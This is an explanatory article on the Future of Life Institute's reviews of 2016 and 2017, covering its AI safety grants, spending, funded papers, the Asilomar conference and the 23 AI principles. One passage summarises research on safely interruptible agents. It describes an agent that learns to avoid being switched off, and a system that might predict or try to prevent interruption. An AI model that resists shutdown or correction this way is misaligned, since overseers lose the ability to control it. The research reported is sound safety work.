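# The Future of Life Institute's reviews of 2016 and 2017: grants, the Asilomar conference and campaigns

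## FLI and its year-end reviews

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry, five people founded it in 2014: Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark of MIT and Anthony Aguirre of UC Santa Cruz, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, who by the end of 2016 worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. FLI held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history* page. Tegmark is its president. Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran the institute in its early days, according to FLI's *About us*. By 2016 it also had a few full-time employees for outreach and other projects, but an unpaid board and volunteers still did most of the management.

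FLI published a review of its year for supporters and the public at the end of both 2016 and 2017. AI safety, or research on keeping AI systems from causing harm, was then a small field, and FLI had just run the field's first formal grants competition. A longer annual report followed some months after each review.

### From Puerto Rico to the first grants round

The grants grew out of a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four themes: the economic effects of AI, how and when people might build human-level AI, law and ethics, and the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass people. The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in the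 session on the intelligence explosion.

FLI's *2015 Making a Difference Annual Report* says 79 people attended the conference and credits it with three results: an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, which more than 8,600 people signed; a document of research priorities; and a $10 million pledge from Musk for a research programme that FLI would run. Musk made the pledge on 15 January, ten days after the conference closed, and gave the letter as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, which Siegel (2015) reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015), which Musk advised, most of the gift was to pay for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and policy.

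FLI called for proposals within weeks, with $6 million of Musk's money to award. Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $105 million in total. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which followed the selection closely, judged that good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000. FLI had to pay out Musk's $6 million in equal parts over three years, so without Open Philanthropy's money, any project lasting only one or two years would have left part of the budget unspent.

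On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winning teams and said their grants totalled $7.1 million. The largest award was $1.5 million, for a research centre at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the smallest was $20,000. The 37 amounts listed in the 2015 annual report add up to about $6.7 million, and FLI did not explain the difference there.

### The reviews and the annual reports

FLI reviewed 2015 in *2015 A Year in Review*. For 2016 it produced a web page and a podcast. The web page has no date, but FLI wrote it "before we start 2017" and mentions the podcast in it, so it dates from the last days of December.

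Most of the page is a list of what visitors had read, watched or listened to. It starts with popular apps and information pages, including a map of 1,100 nuclear targets from a declassified American list of 1956. Nine articles and five podcast episodes follow, then a long account of conferences that FLI members attended and a tribute to the volunteer of the year. The page lists no papers that the grants paid for. What the research money had produced by then is covered only in the podcast and the annual report.

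The podcast, FLI's *FLI 2016* (2016), came out on 30 December. Ariel Conn, FLI's director of media and communications, had spent a couple of weeks asking founders and staff for their highlights of the year and their hopes for the next. Krakovna singled out three papers the grants had contributed to, and Aguirre said that research results were starting to arrive but that "it's still early days". A good part of the episode is about other people's achievements. Tegmark's highlights included the signing of the Paris climate agreement and a United Nations vote to negotiate on nuclear weapons, and Conn closed by naming 25 organisations she had enjoyed working with.

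The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report* is a fuller document of 20 pages, and its URL suggests that it dates from May 2017. After a message from Tegmark and two pages of headline numbers, it describes the year's main projects and breaks down spending. Seven pages then list papers by grantees (the researchers and teams the grants funded), nearly all with a sentence or more on what the paper contributes. Because of the late date, FLI oddly counted organising its January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, among its greatest accomplishments of 2016, then listed the conference itself first among those of 2017.

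For 2017, FLI released the podcast first, on 21 December. In FLI's *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017), ten people discussed the Asilomar conference and the 23 principles that came out of it, a short film against autonomous weapons, an award in honour of a Soviet naval officer, and a second grants competition that FLI had just opened. They also mentioned less noticed work, such as the roughly 1,000 hours volunteers spent producing 55 translations of FLI's web pages in nine languages.

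The later *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) covered much the same material under the heading of FLI's "biggest events" and added Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Despite the title, FLI published the newsletter on 18 January 2018. It gave the grantees one sentence, which mentioned technical problems, workshops and papers without naming any. Kumar nonetheless called the first grants round "successful" when announcing the second.

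The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Making a Difference Annual Report*, whose file address suggests a date of February 2018, has the same layout as the 2016 report but covers the grants more briefly. The opening pages of numbers in the 2016 report include a block on grantees' papers and workshops. In the 2017 report, those pages cover the conference, the principles, videos, web traffic, press coverage and the nuclear treaty, and the grantees' output is summarized in a sentence further in. The 2017 report again lists the papers but no longer notes what they contributed.

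### What FLI spent

FLI reported each year's spending as a total and a set of percentages, and never presented the years together. The dollar amounts below are each year's total multiplied by its percentages, so they reflect the rounding in FLI's figures.

| Year | Total spent | AI research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.9 million | 89% (about $2.58 million) | 3% (about $87,000) |
| 2016 | $2.6 million | 84% (about $2.18 million) | 7% (about $182,000) |
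| 2017 | $2.0 million | 61% (about $1.22 million) | 26% (about $520,000) |

FLI's research spending fell by about $960,000 between 2016 and 2017, more than its total spending did. Spending on outreach, which FLI relabelled "outreach and education" in 2017, nearly tripled.

The shift in spending from research to outreach was only partly a change of emphasis. Research spending consisted mainly of payments on grants that FLI had awarded in 2015. FLI chose no new teams in 2016 or 2017 and opened its second competition only in December 2017, so research spending was bound to shrink as projects ended. If all research spending went to the 37 teams, they had received about $6 million by the end of 2017, which left roughly $1.1 million of the announced total to pay. The growth in outreach did reflect a change of emphasis. FLI spent the outreach money mainly on its website and educational videos.

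The timing of the payments is hard to reconstruct. FLI described most of them as "first installments" of multi-year projects in its 2015 report and used nearly the same sentence in its 2016 report. In the 2017 report, it described most payments as "second installments". Some teams may have received their first money only in 2016, or FLI may have reused the 2015 sentence without updating it.

Nuclear weapons feature far more prominently in FLI's reports than in its spending. In 2016, research, outreach and conferences made up 97% of spending, and FLI divided the remaining 3% between nuclear projects and general project support. The larger share was 2%, so the nuclear projects cost at most about $52,000. Yet FLI listed its nuclear conference and divestment campaign first among that year's accomplishments. FLI probably counted some of its nuclear work as outreach, since that work included a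 video and several web apps.

FLI said in both years that it had spent nothing on fundraising and very little on administration. In the 2016 report, it credited its unpaid board and volunteers. But Open Philanthropy considered an all-volunteer organisation "somewhat risky in general", and gave the example that FLI had no public relations professional during the first grants round, even though the grants attracted press attention. FLI's spending in these years was small compared with what came later. Its expenses for 2024 were $17.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which draws on tax filings.

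### Highlights and goals

Staff chose the podcasts' contents by saying what had excited them, and the annual reports have a section headed "Major Accomplishments". This is a reasonable way to thank donors and volunteers, which FLI does at length in both reports, but it doesn't help much in finding out what went wrong. FLI's documents for 2016 and 2017 include no review of what became of the goals it had set a year earlier.

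In the 2015 annual report, Tegmark listed four goals for 2016 and beyond: expanding the work on beneficial AI, starting a similar programme for beneficial biotechnology, reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, and doing more outreach. FLI wrote that it already had working relationships with biotechnology researchers. The 2016 report has pages on AI, nuclear weapons and outreach, but it doesn't mention a biotechnology programme or explain its absence. FLI may have dropped the idea, postponed it, or looked for funding and failed to find it.

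The podcasts are sometimes more candid, perhaps because the speakers had no script. At the end of 2016, Chita-Tegmark hoped that more social scientists would study the effects of AI on people. A year later she called 2017 a fantastic start on bringing in other disciplines, but said that they had only managed to "scratch the surface". Listeners have to remember her earlier hope to recognise this as a report on its progress.

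FLI had plans against which it could have reported its progress. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*, the write-up of a further grant in 2016, refers to the major activities FLI planned for that year and expresses "some reservations" about FLI's plans at the time. At least one large donor therefore knew in advance what FLI planned to do.

In its own review of 2016, by contrast, Open Philanthropy quoted the previous year's plan section by section and reported what had happened. It had hoped to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants, and recommended a little over $21 million. It had expected to become independent of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which it grew, by the end of the year, but reported that it had not because the work was more complex than anticipated. It had also hoped to publish a summary of lessons from the history of philanthropy,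 but had not, and said it might or might not do so in 2017. It also gave readers a forecast they could check: grants would probably total at least $100 million in 2017, and a total below $80 million would be quite surprising.

In December 2016, a donor who compared the charities working on AI risk advised each of them to publish a short document every year, preferably in early December, with its main goals for the next year and a brief account of how far it had met its previous ones. A simple table would give income and spending for three years, a projection for the next, and the number of employees. FLI's annual reports contain some of this information, spread over separate documents, but not the projection.

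The comparison is a little unfair to FLI. Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016 and had professional staff to account for them, while FLI spent $2.6 million and relied on volunteers for much of its work. Many of Open Philanthropy's targets were also amounts of money to give away, which are easy to check but measure activity more than effect. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $11 million for work on AI risk, and wrote that it could not yet point to any tangible impact there. If FLI had compared its results with its goals, its donors would have learned what happened to the biotechnology programme, though not whether the grants had made AI safer.

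There is also some evidence that fundraising affected how FLI described its own work. During the first grants round, FLI gave Open Philanthropy an estimate, based on a poll of its reviewers, of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the estimate had implied. It did not accuse FLI of hiding anything, and noted that FLI had shared every proposal and the panel's written reports. It attributed the discrepancy to FLI being both a partner in the selection and an organisation asking for funds, which gave FLI a reason to present the proposals favourably. Open Philanthropy could check the estimate against the proposals, which most readers of a year-end review do not have.

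## What the grants produced

FLI intended its first round of grants to fund research that other funders would not. In its call for proposals, reproduced in *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI limited the grants to research on making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than the usual goal of making it more capable. It also told applicants that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, or for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

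### How FLI chose the teams

FLI released its call for proposals on 22 January 2015 and gave applicants until 1 March to send a short summary, a draft budget of up to 200 words and a CV. A panel of expert reviewers screened these, and FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals (Tegmark, 2015, *AI grant results*). The full proposals, due on 17 May, could run to 15 pages, or 20 for a research centre. Outside experts reviewed them confidentially, and a panel ranked them by "expected positive impact per dollar" and adjusted budgets where it saw fit. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education.

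The call offered between $100,000 and $500,000 for an ordinary project, but FLI later urged finalists to ask for less. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the write-up of Open Philanthropy's contribution, quotes an email in which FLI predicted that $250,000 projects would be much more likely to win funding than $500,000 ones, and $100,000 projects more likely still. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing. It suspected that the pressure to cut budgets had helped drive away some strong teams from leading institutions, and that this was partly why cutting-edge topics such as deep learning were under-represented among the winners.

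### Reconciling the totals

FLI has given several figures for the size of the round, though it usually quoted $7.1 million. The largest, $11 million, is in the headline of its July 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, and combines Musk's whole pledge with Open Philanthropy's contribution. FLI planned to hold back $4 million of this for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. That left $7,186,000, close to the usual figure, of which $6 million came from Musk and the rest, about a sixth, from Open Philanthropy. The individual awards total only about $6.7 million, however, and *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a page on FLI's current website, puts the total at $6.5 million.

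FLI's spending supports the lower figures. Roughly $6 million had gone to research by the end of 2017. The percentages in FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) imply that it spent another $2.25 million in 2018, but more than $1.5 million of that went to ten new teams. That left at most $750,000 for the original 37, whose last grants were due to end in August 2018, so the first round came to no more than about $6.7 million. FLI's rules allowed it to renew a grant at a reduced level or not at all, which could account for some of the shortfall.

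### Counting the papers

In the opening pages of its *2016 Annual Report*, FLI credited its grantees with 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers" and 87 workshops that they had "organized and/or participated in". The workshop figure mostly measures attendance, because the grants paid for only 15 workshops, along with five academic courses.

The first figure doesn't match the list of papers at the back of the same report, which has 42 entries. Seven of them name no venue that would have reviewed the work:

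- a technical report by Bostrom, issued by his own institute at Oxford
- three papers on reasoning about mathematics by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues
- one paper each by Andrew Critch, Owain Evans and colleagues, and Erin Taylor

Some of these may have passed review elsewhere. Of the other 35, seven are workshop papers and one is a symposium paper, and workshops and symposia often review papers less strictly than main conferences do. The remaining 27 appeared in conference proceedings or journals, and include a two-page article in *Science*. Elsewhere in the report, FLI more cautiously claimed "over 40 academic publications", which is about right.

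The list of papers also names only 18 of the 37 grantees, and one entry names no grantee. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the mathematics of safe AI, produced six papers, more than any other team. Absence from the list is weak evidence about a team's work, because four grants were for conferences and education, and other teams may have needed more than the first year and a half to publish.

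FLI's *2017 Annual Report* reports 33 academic papers and participation in 118 conferences and workshops for 2017. The earlier count was 43 papers over about 18 months, so the rate rose slightly, from about 2.4 papers a month to 2.75. The two counts total 76, but when FLI announced its second set of winners in July 2018, Krakovna still said that the first round had supported "over 40 papers".

### Three of the papers

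The three papers that Krakovna singled out in FLI's podcast for 2016 give some idea of what the researchers found, which the counts do not.

**Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning** came from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to maximise a numerical reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches someone act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. The Berkeley group turned this into a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity only the human knows. The robot therefore does better by finding out what the human wants, and the human does better by teaching it, even through actions that would be wasteful if the human were alone. The group also showed that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who has incomplete information,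 which researchers already knew how to approach.

People make mistakes, which makes it harder to infer their preferences from their behaviour. Evans's team, also funded by an FLI grant, modelled people who procrastinate or lack information and tried to infer their preferences. But a person who keeps eating sweets may like them a great deal or may have weak self-control, and it's impossible to tell which from the behaviour alone.

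**Safely interruptible agents** was a collaboration between Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. A robot that earns reward for work indoors and outdoors may learn to stay indoors if its operators switch it off whenever it is out in the rain, because outdoor work then tends to end early and earn less. Armstrong and Orseau called an agent safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, already has this property under suitable conditions. Q-learning values each action by the best move that could follow it, so an operator forcing a different move matters less. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the move that actually followed and needs a small modification to be safely interruptible.

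Krakovna described the paper as formalising what it means for an agent to have no incentive to avoid shutdown. The donor who compared AI risk charities in December 2016 read it more narrowly, as a result about interruptions during training that would not stop a system from predicting an interruption or trying to prevent one.

**Logical induction**, by Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, is about uncertainty in mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so it gives no guidance on how confident to be in a conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted. The MIRI team imagined a market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. Prices are acceptable if no trader using a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profits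 while risking only a limited loss. The team constructed an algorithm that sets acceptable prices, though it is far too slow for practical use. They proved that its prices become consistent over time, and that it often learns to predict patterns in mathematics long before it can prove them. FLI hoped that the work would help AI systems reason about their own successors.

The donor called the paper very impressive, and reported a year later that Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one reviewer admired the paper. The paper is also one of the seven entries on FLI's list without a peer-reviewed venue, so peer review was evidently a poor guide to which papers would matter to other funders.

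FLI can take only part of the credit for these results. Conn introduced Krakovna's choices by saying that many of the year's papers had received "at least partial funding" from FLI. Two of Krakovna's three choices came from institutes that already specialised in the subject and had other donors.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

The fullest assessment of the round is the Open Philanthropy Project's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It is not quite independent, because Open Philanthropy had helped fund the round, FLI's staff read the update before publication, and many of the judgements came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. Dewey had not evaluated the projects in depth and had fairly low confidence in his ratings. Open Philanthropy named few of the projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation,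 but sorted most of them into groups.

| Projects | Number | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help AI safety research grow |
| Promising | 9 | Might have merited direct funding, and unlikely to have happened without the round |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway, and unlikely to have merited direct funding |
| People and groups in effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible | 8 | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar work anyway |
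| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable, and Open Philanthropy has since funded both itself |

If the groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects, and Open Philanthropy gave no verdict on the other eight. The nine promising projects are the clearest evidence that FLI's money made a difference, because Open Philanthropy thought they were good and would not otherwise have existed.

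Open Philanthropy also tried to assess the effect of its own contribution. About eight of the winning projects had been "below the bar" for funding when it decided to contribute. Judging by the grantees' own first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Without the extra money, the panel might still have funded some of the eight by cutting other teams' budgets.

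Open Philanthropy's influence on the selection may have mattered as much as its money. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, sat on the first-round panel and argued for 11 proposals, ten of which advanced. Open Philanthropy believed those ten would have failed without him, and four of them won grants. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought the benefits of taking part justified the money, but was less sure they justified the substantial time he spent on it.

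One possible benefit outside the projects was FLI's influence on government funders. An NSF official had approached Russell partly because of FLI's 2015 open letter, and Russell had persuaded the NSF to include language similar to FLI's in its own call for proposals. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether publicity about the grants had influenced a DARPA programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence of a link.

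Open Philanthropy was surprised that many three-year projects cost around $60,000 a year on average, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. According to its 2015 write-up, FLI had told finalists to make their budgets as small as they could, which likely explains the low figures. A team with that little money could more easily add to existing work than start a new line of research.

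Open Philanthropy's main worry, which had grown since 2015, was that researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. FLI's *An International Request for Proposals*, a list of questions and answers for applicants, had already called this practice "fishing for money" and promised that FLI would not fund such proposals, or would stop funding any it had accepted by mistake. The list of papers shows how hard that rule is to enforce. It includes work on counting the solutions to logical formulas and on protecting privacy in statistical experiments. FLI's notes reasonably connect both to safety, but researchers might well have written the same papers without a safety grant.

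The grantees complained that FLI issued most multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for them to plan research and get hires approved by their universities. FLI did this because of the way its own funding arrived. Open Philanthropy thought that true multi-year grants would have been easier on the grantees and called this a minor lesson. However, the yearly system gave FLI a regular chance to stop paying for relabelled work, because each renewal depended on a progress report. FLI did not mention in its 2016 annual report whether it had ever used that chance.

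### Consensus as a product

The donor who compared charities in 2016 had planned to judge FLI by the research it funded, but gave up on this approach after reading more than 26 of the papers. Much of the money had gone to shorter-term projects, and the more valuable long-term work was often done at places such as MIRI, which donors could support directly. Exceptions included a paper by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues on getting useful work out of unreliable agents, which donors could have supported only through FLI.

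The donor concluded that FLI's main work was building consensus. FLI had persuaded leading AI researchers to sign the 2015 open letter and plausibly deserved some of the credit for AI safety becoming respectable, but it was hard to say how much. The donor judged the grants similarly in the review of 2017, finding that many more academics were now working on AI safety but that it was hard to tell how many were doing so because of FLI. Open Philanthropy believed that the grant round had drawn researchers from neighbouring fields into safety work and made the subject seem more legitimate, but it could not estimate the size of the effect either.

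This is a reasonable way to judge a programme meant to start a field, though it makes failure hard to detect. DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI were publishing safety research by 2016, and academic interest might have grown a lot without FLI.

### The second round

FLI's staff thought the field's growth had left gaps. At the end of 2016 Richard Mallah, its director of AI projects, said that mainstream AI research did not support work on value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and actions fit what people want. The first round of grants had included three projects on learning human preferences, but Mallah wanted more. In FLI's podcast looking back on 2017, Tegmark said that near-term safety problems now attracted "quite a bit of funding", but that there was "virtually no funding" for the safety of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human.

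Tegmark was exaggerating. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave an award to MIRI, whose first-round FLI project was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. In the same podcast, Krakovna said more carefully that long-term research was still the most neglected area, though it had also been getting more attention.

FLI opened its second competition on 20 December 2017 and restricted it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) asked applicants either to address AGI directly or to explain why their work was a necessary step towards making it safe. Despite the new focus, FLI kept most of the old procedure, including the two-stage review, the yearly renewals and, word for word, the warning against fishing for money. It lowered the expected size of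 a project grant to between $50,000 and $400,000.

In this round, FLI received applications from 181 teams asking for $47 million and awarded $2 million to ten of them. About one applicant in 18 succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015.

*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winners. The two largest awards, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for a programme on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study how to make competing developers keep to safety agreements during a race to build AI. Evans and Stefano Ermon, both grantees from the first round, won again. The average award was $200,000, or about $67,000 a year over three years, hardly more than the budgets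 that had surprised Open Philanthropy.

Conn wrote that both rounds were part of Musk's original pledge. The second round used half of what FLI had held back in 2015, but she did not say what would happen to the rest.

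## The Asilomar conference and its 23 principles

In January 2017, FLI brought its first-round grantees to the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, for a two-day workshop to present their work. A conference of two and a half days on the future of AI followed, with a much wider guest list. It was a sequel to the earlier conference in Puerto Rico, and its main product was a set of 23 principles for AI.

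### The workshop and the conference

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists workshop talks by 25 grant winners, on subjects from teaching machines human values to verifying software and governing AI. A "red-team" panel discussed what could go wrong with AGI. The main conference followed, with a day on economics and jobs, a day on human-level AI and superintelligence, and a final morning on law, policy and ethics. The speakers included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. All four now lead companies that FLI grades on safety.

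The blogger Scott Alexander attended the conference and described it in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He called it partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. One speaker described a postdoc who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. Alexander thought the programme let sceptics easily explain their attendance by saying they had come for the sessions on jobs and weapons. He judged that the conference had made it common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, though he added that this did not depend entirely on whether they actually agreed.

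FLI has given three figures for attendance: about 160 in its annual report for 2016, 146 in its annual report for 2017, and over 200 in the newsletter by Kumar. Conn's captions to the group photograph and the accompanying list of absentees together cover 157 people. They omit at least two people on the programme, Hassabis and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, so about 160 is the most likely figure. The count of 146 may leave out FLI's nine local organisers.

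Richard Mallah presented a map of technical AI safety research that he had made for the conference with advice from people in the field. He arranged hundreds of topics in a hierarchy, with two levels of explanation for each, notes on how they connect and nearly 500 references. FLI published the material as a survey paper, a flat map and an interactive graphic. In FLI's podcast for 2017, Mallah said that people at Asilomar had used the map to coordinate their work, though he gave no examples.

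### How FLI wrote the principles

Anthony Aguirre dated the start of the drafting to 2016, when FLI's members began collecting ideas among themselves and then from others. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process, which went roughly as follows:

1. FLI read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology.
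2. It looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles.
3. Before the conference, it surveyed the attendees and revised the draft substantially to take in their suggestions.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They added several principles and improved others, and in some cases produced competing versions of the same one.
5. FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of participants.

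FLI has revised the article since 2017, but Gizmodo reported the same 90% threshold at the time. In the article, FLI did not give the response rate or list the proposals that fell short.

The threshold probably favored broad statements over specific ones, because any 17 of the 160 people could block a wording by withholding support. Alexander, who took part in the group discussions over lunch, thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", but he enjoyed watching very clever people debate them. A philosopher calmly led Alexander's table to agreement, but he heard that people at other tables had nearly come to blows. Some attendees rolled their eyes at the project.

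### The text

FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five principles on research, 13 on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The research principles cover the aims and funding of AI research and relations between researchers and policymakers. The ethics and values group includes principles on safety, privacy, shared prosperity and human control, and one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

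Under **race avoidance** (principle 5), teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The worry is that a team that stops to test may lose to one that doesn't. The principle applies to teams collectively and doesn't commit any of them to hold back alone.

**Judicial transparency** (principle 8) is one of the more concrete principles. Under it, any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. This was already a practical matter in 2017. Alexander gave the example of a prisoner who asks why he was refused parole and learns that nobody can find out.

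**Risks** (principle 21) covers catastrophic and existential risks, meaning those that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently destroy its future. Planning and mitigation must be proportional to their expected impact. Taken literally, this could justify spending heavily on an unlikely disaster, because expected impact is an event's probability multiplied by the harm it would do.

**Recursive self-improvement** (principle 22) requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The fear behind it is the intelligence explosion discussed in Puerto Rico, which could soon take AI beyond what its developers can test.

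Under the **common good** principle (principle 23), superintelligence should be developed only if the work serves ethical ideals that many people share and benefits everyone, not just one country or company. The principle does not specify who would judge whether a project qualifies.

Nearly all the principles use "should". The word "must" appears in only three, on liberty, on catastrophic risks and on self-improving systems.

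### "Real teeth"

In the 2017 annual report, Max Tegmark contrasted the principles with FLI's 2015 open letter, which had referred only vaguely to keeping AI beneficial. He wrote that the principles had "real teeth" because they explicitly mention recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk. All three appear in the text, and in 2015 FLI evidently did not think it could get so many researchers to sign a statement that named them.

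The principles, however, create no body to check compliance, no duty to report and no penalty. Principle 22 does not specify who must apply the strict measures, or who decides that a system needs them. Gizmodo pointed out at the time that the principles included no provision for enforcing or updating them and did not call for government oversight, so developers could ignore them without consequence. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who had attended, replied that norms can work without legal penalties. His example was the United States, which had not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but abided by it anyway because breaking such a strong norm would be politically damaging. That norm is backed by a treaty, though, and it is much easier to tell whether an army has laid a mine than whether a company has skimped on safety.

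In a podcast at the end of 2017, Aguirre said that FLI and others were still working out which laws, standards and agreements might be good, and that "not that much action has been taken anywhere". He mentioned "little bits of legislation here and there" and expected much more from governments and companies. His colleague Jessica Cussins called the traction the principles had gained "really amazing", citing the growing number of initiatives on ethical AI. This is broadly consistent with Aguirre's account, since most of those initiatives were also still producing statements.

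FLI's other evidence was the list of signatures. About 880 AI and robotics researchers had signed when Gizmodo covered the principles soon after their release. FLI counted 1,273 AI researchers in its report on 2017, and the number had reached 1,797 by March 2026, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. Nearly half of those researchers signed within the first few weeks. Another 3,923 people have signed, and anyone can add a name through FLI's website.

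Tegmark said in the podcast that the list made it "impossible" to dismiss concerns about superintelligence as coming from people "who have no clue about AI". This is partly fair, but a signature is weak evidence that the signatory shares those concerns. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and told FLI that he agreed with principle 19, which warns against assuming an upper limit on what AI will be able to do, but that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He considered that a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill people. To its credit, FLI published his doubts alongside praise from other signatories.

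### Critics inside and outside the room

FLI's 2017 annual report lists four news outlets that mentioned the principles. Its link for The Guardian leads to a commentary of 1 February 2017 whose headline called for "messy democratic discussions about the future". The report does not respond to the commentary.

The democratic objection has also been raised against an earlier meeting at Asilomar. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met there to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. Admirers remember the meeting as a model of responsible science. Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, objects that the researchers set the agenda for principles that would govern their own work.

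Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, apply the same objection to FLI. The public could read the principles and watch the talks, but had no say in the agenda or the text. Blue and Hogan also think the people involved in the 2017 meeting were worse placed to regulate themselves than those involved in the 1975 one, because so many of them had a financial interest in AI. They quote Paul Berg, the biochemist who organised the 1975 conference, as warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". They also note that by 1976 the US National Institutes of Health had made the 1975 recommendations conditions of research funding, whereas FLI's principles named no institution that might do the same.

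Some of Blue and Hogan's other charges are weaker. They write that over 1,000 people attended, several times the real number, and that the critical scholar Meredith Whittaker was absent, although she is in FLI's group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose work on the harms of AI they cite, spoke on the law panel. But five other critics they name, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are missing from FLI's lists. Blue and Hogan also argue that the principles draw attention from present harms to a distant future. However, only five of the 23 are about longer-term issues, and the principles on privacy and judicial decisions concern things AI was already affecting.

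Other critics wanted a stronger text. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called the two principles on transparency "much too narrow", since many actions of advanced AI will be too complex and subtle for people to notice. He wanted developers to disclose what their systems are for and how they work. Lin complained that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values are. He said a system aligned with the wrong values could be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

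FLI answered that the text was only a beginning. *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) called the principles "aspirational goals" and material for discussion. Aguirre defended the vagueness of the first principle, on "beneficial intelligence", by saying he hoped people would interpret it in many ways, so long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools. FLI later published interviews with 15 researchers and a series of articles on individual principles, which tens of thousands of people read. This met part of the demand for wider discussion, but the attendees had already settled the text.

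### From principles to a call for a ban

FLI still says on its home page that it is best known for the principles. Blue and Hogan, who consider them harmful, agree that they were influential. Citing a comparison of AI principles by Fjeld and colleagues (2020), they place the Asilomar principles among the first such documents for a public audience and credit them with setting the agenda for later ones. Governments, companies and campaigners produced many more. In 2023 Attard-Frost and colleagues reviewed 47 sets of guidelines and concluded that competition and secrecy in business undermine principles such as fairness and accountability in practice.

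It is harder to show that the Asilomar text caused any of this. Many people were worried about AI at the time, and a later document may resemble the Asilomar text because both draw on the same ideas. Official recognition is easier to trace. For example, *California ACR 96* (2023), a resolution of the state legislature, reproduces the 23 principles in full but doesn't require developers to do anything.

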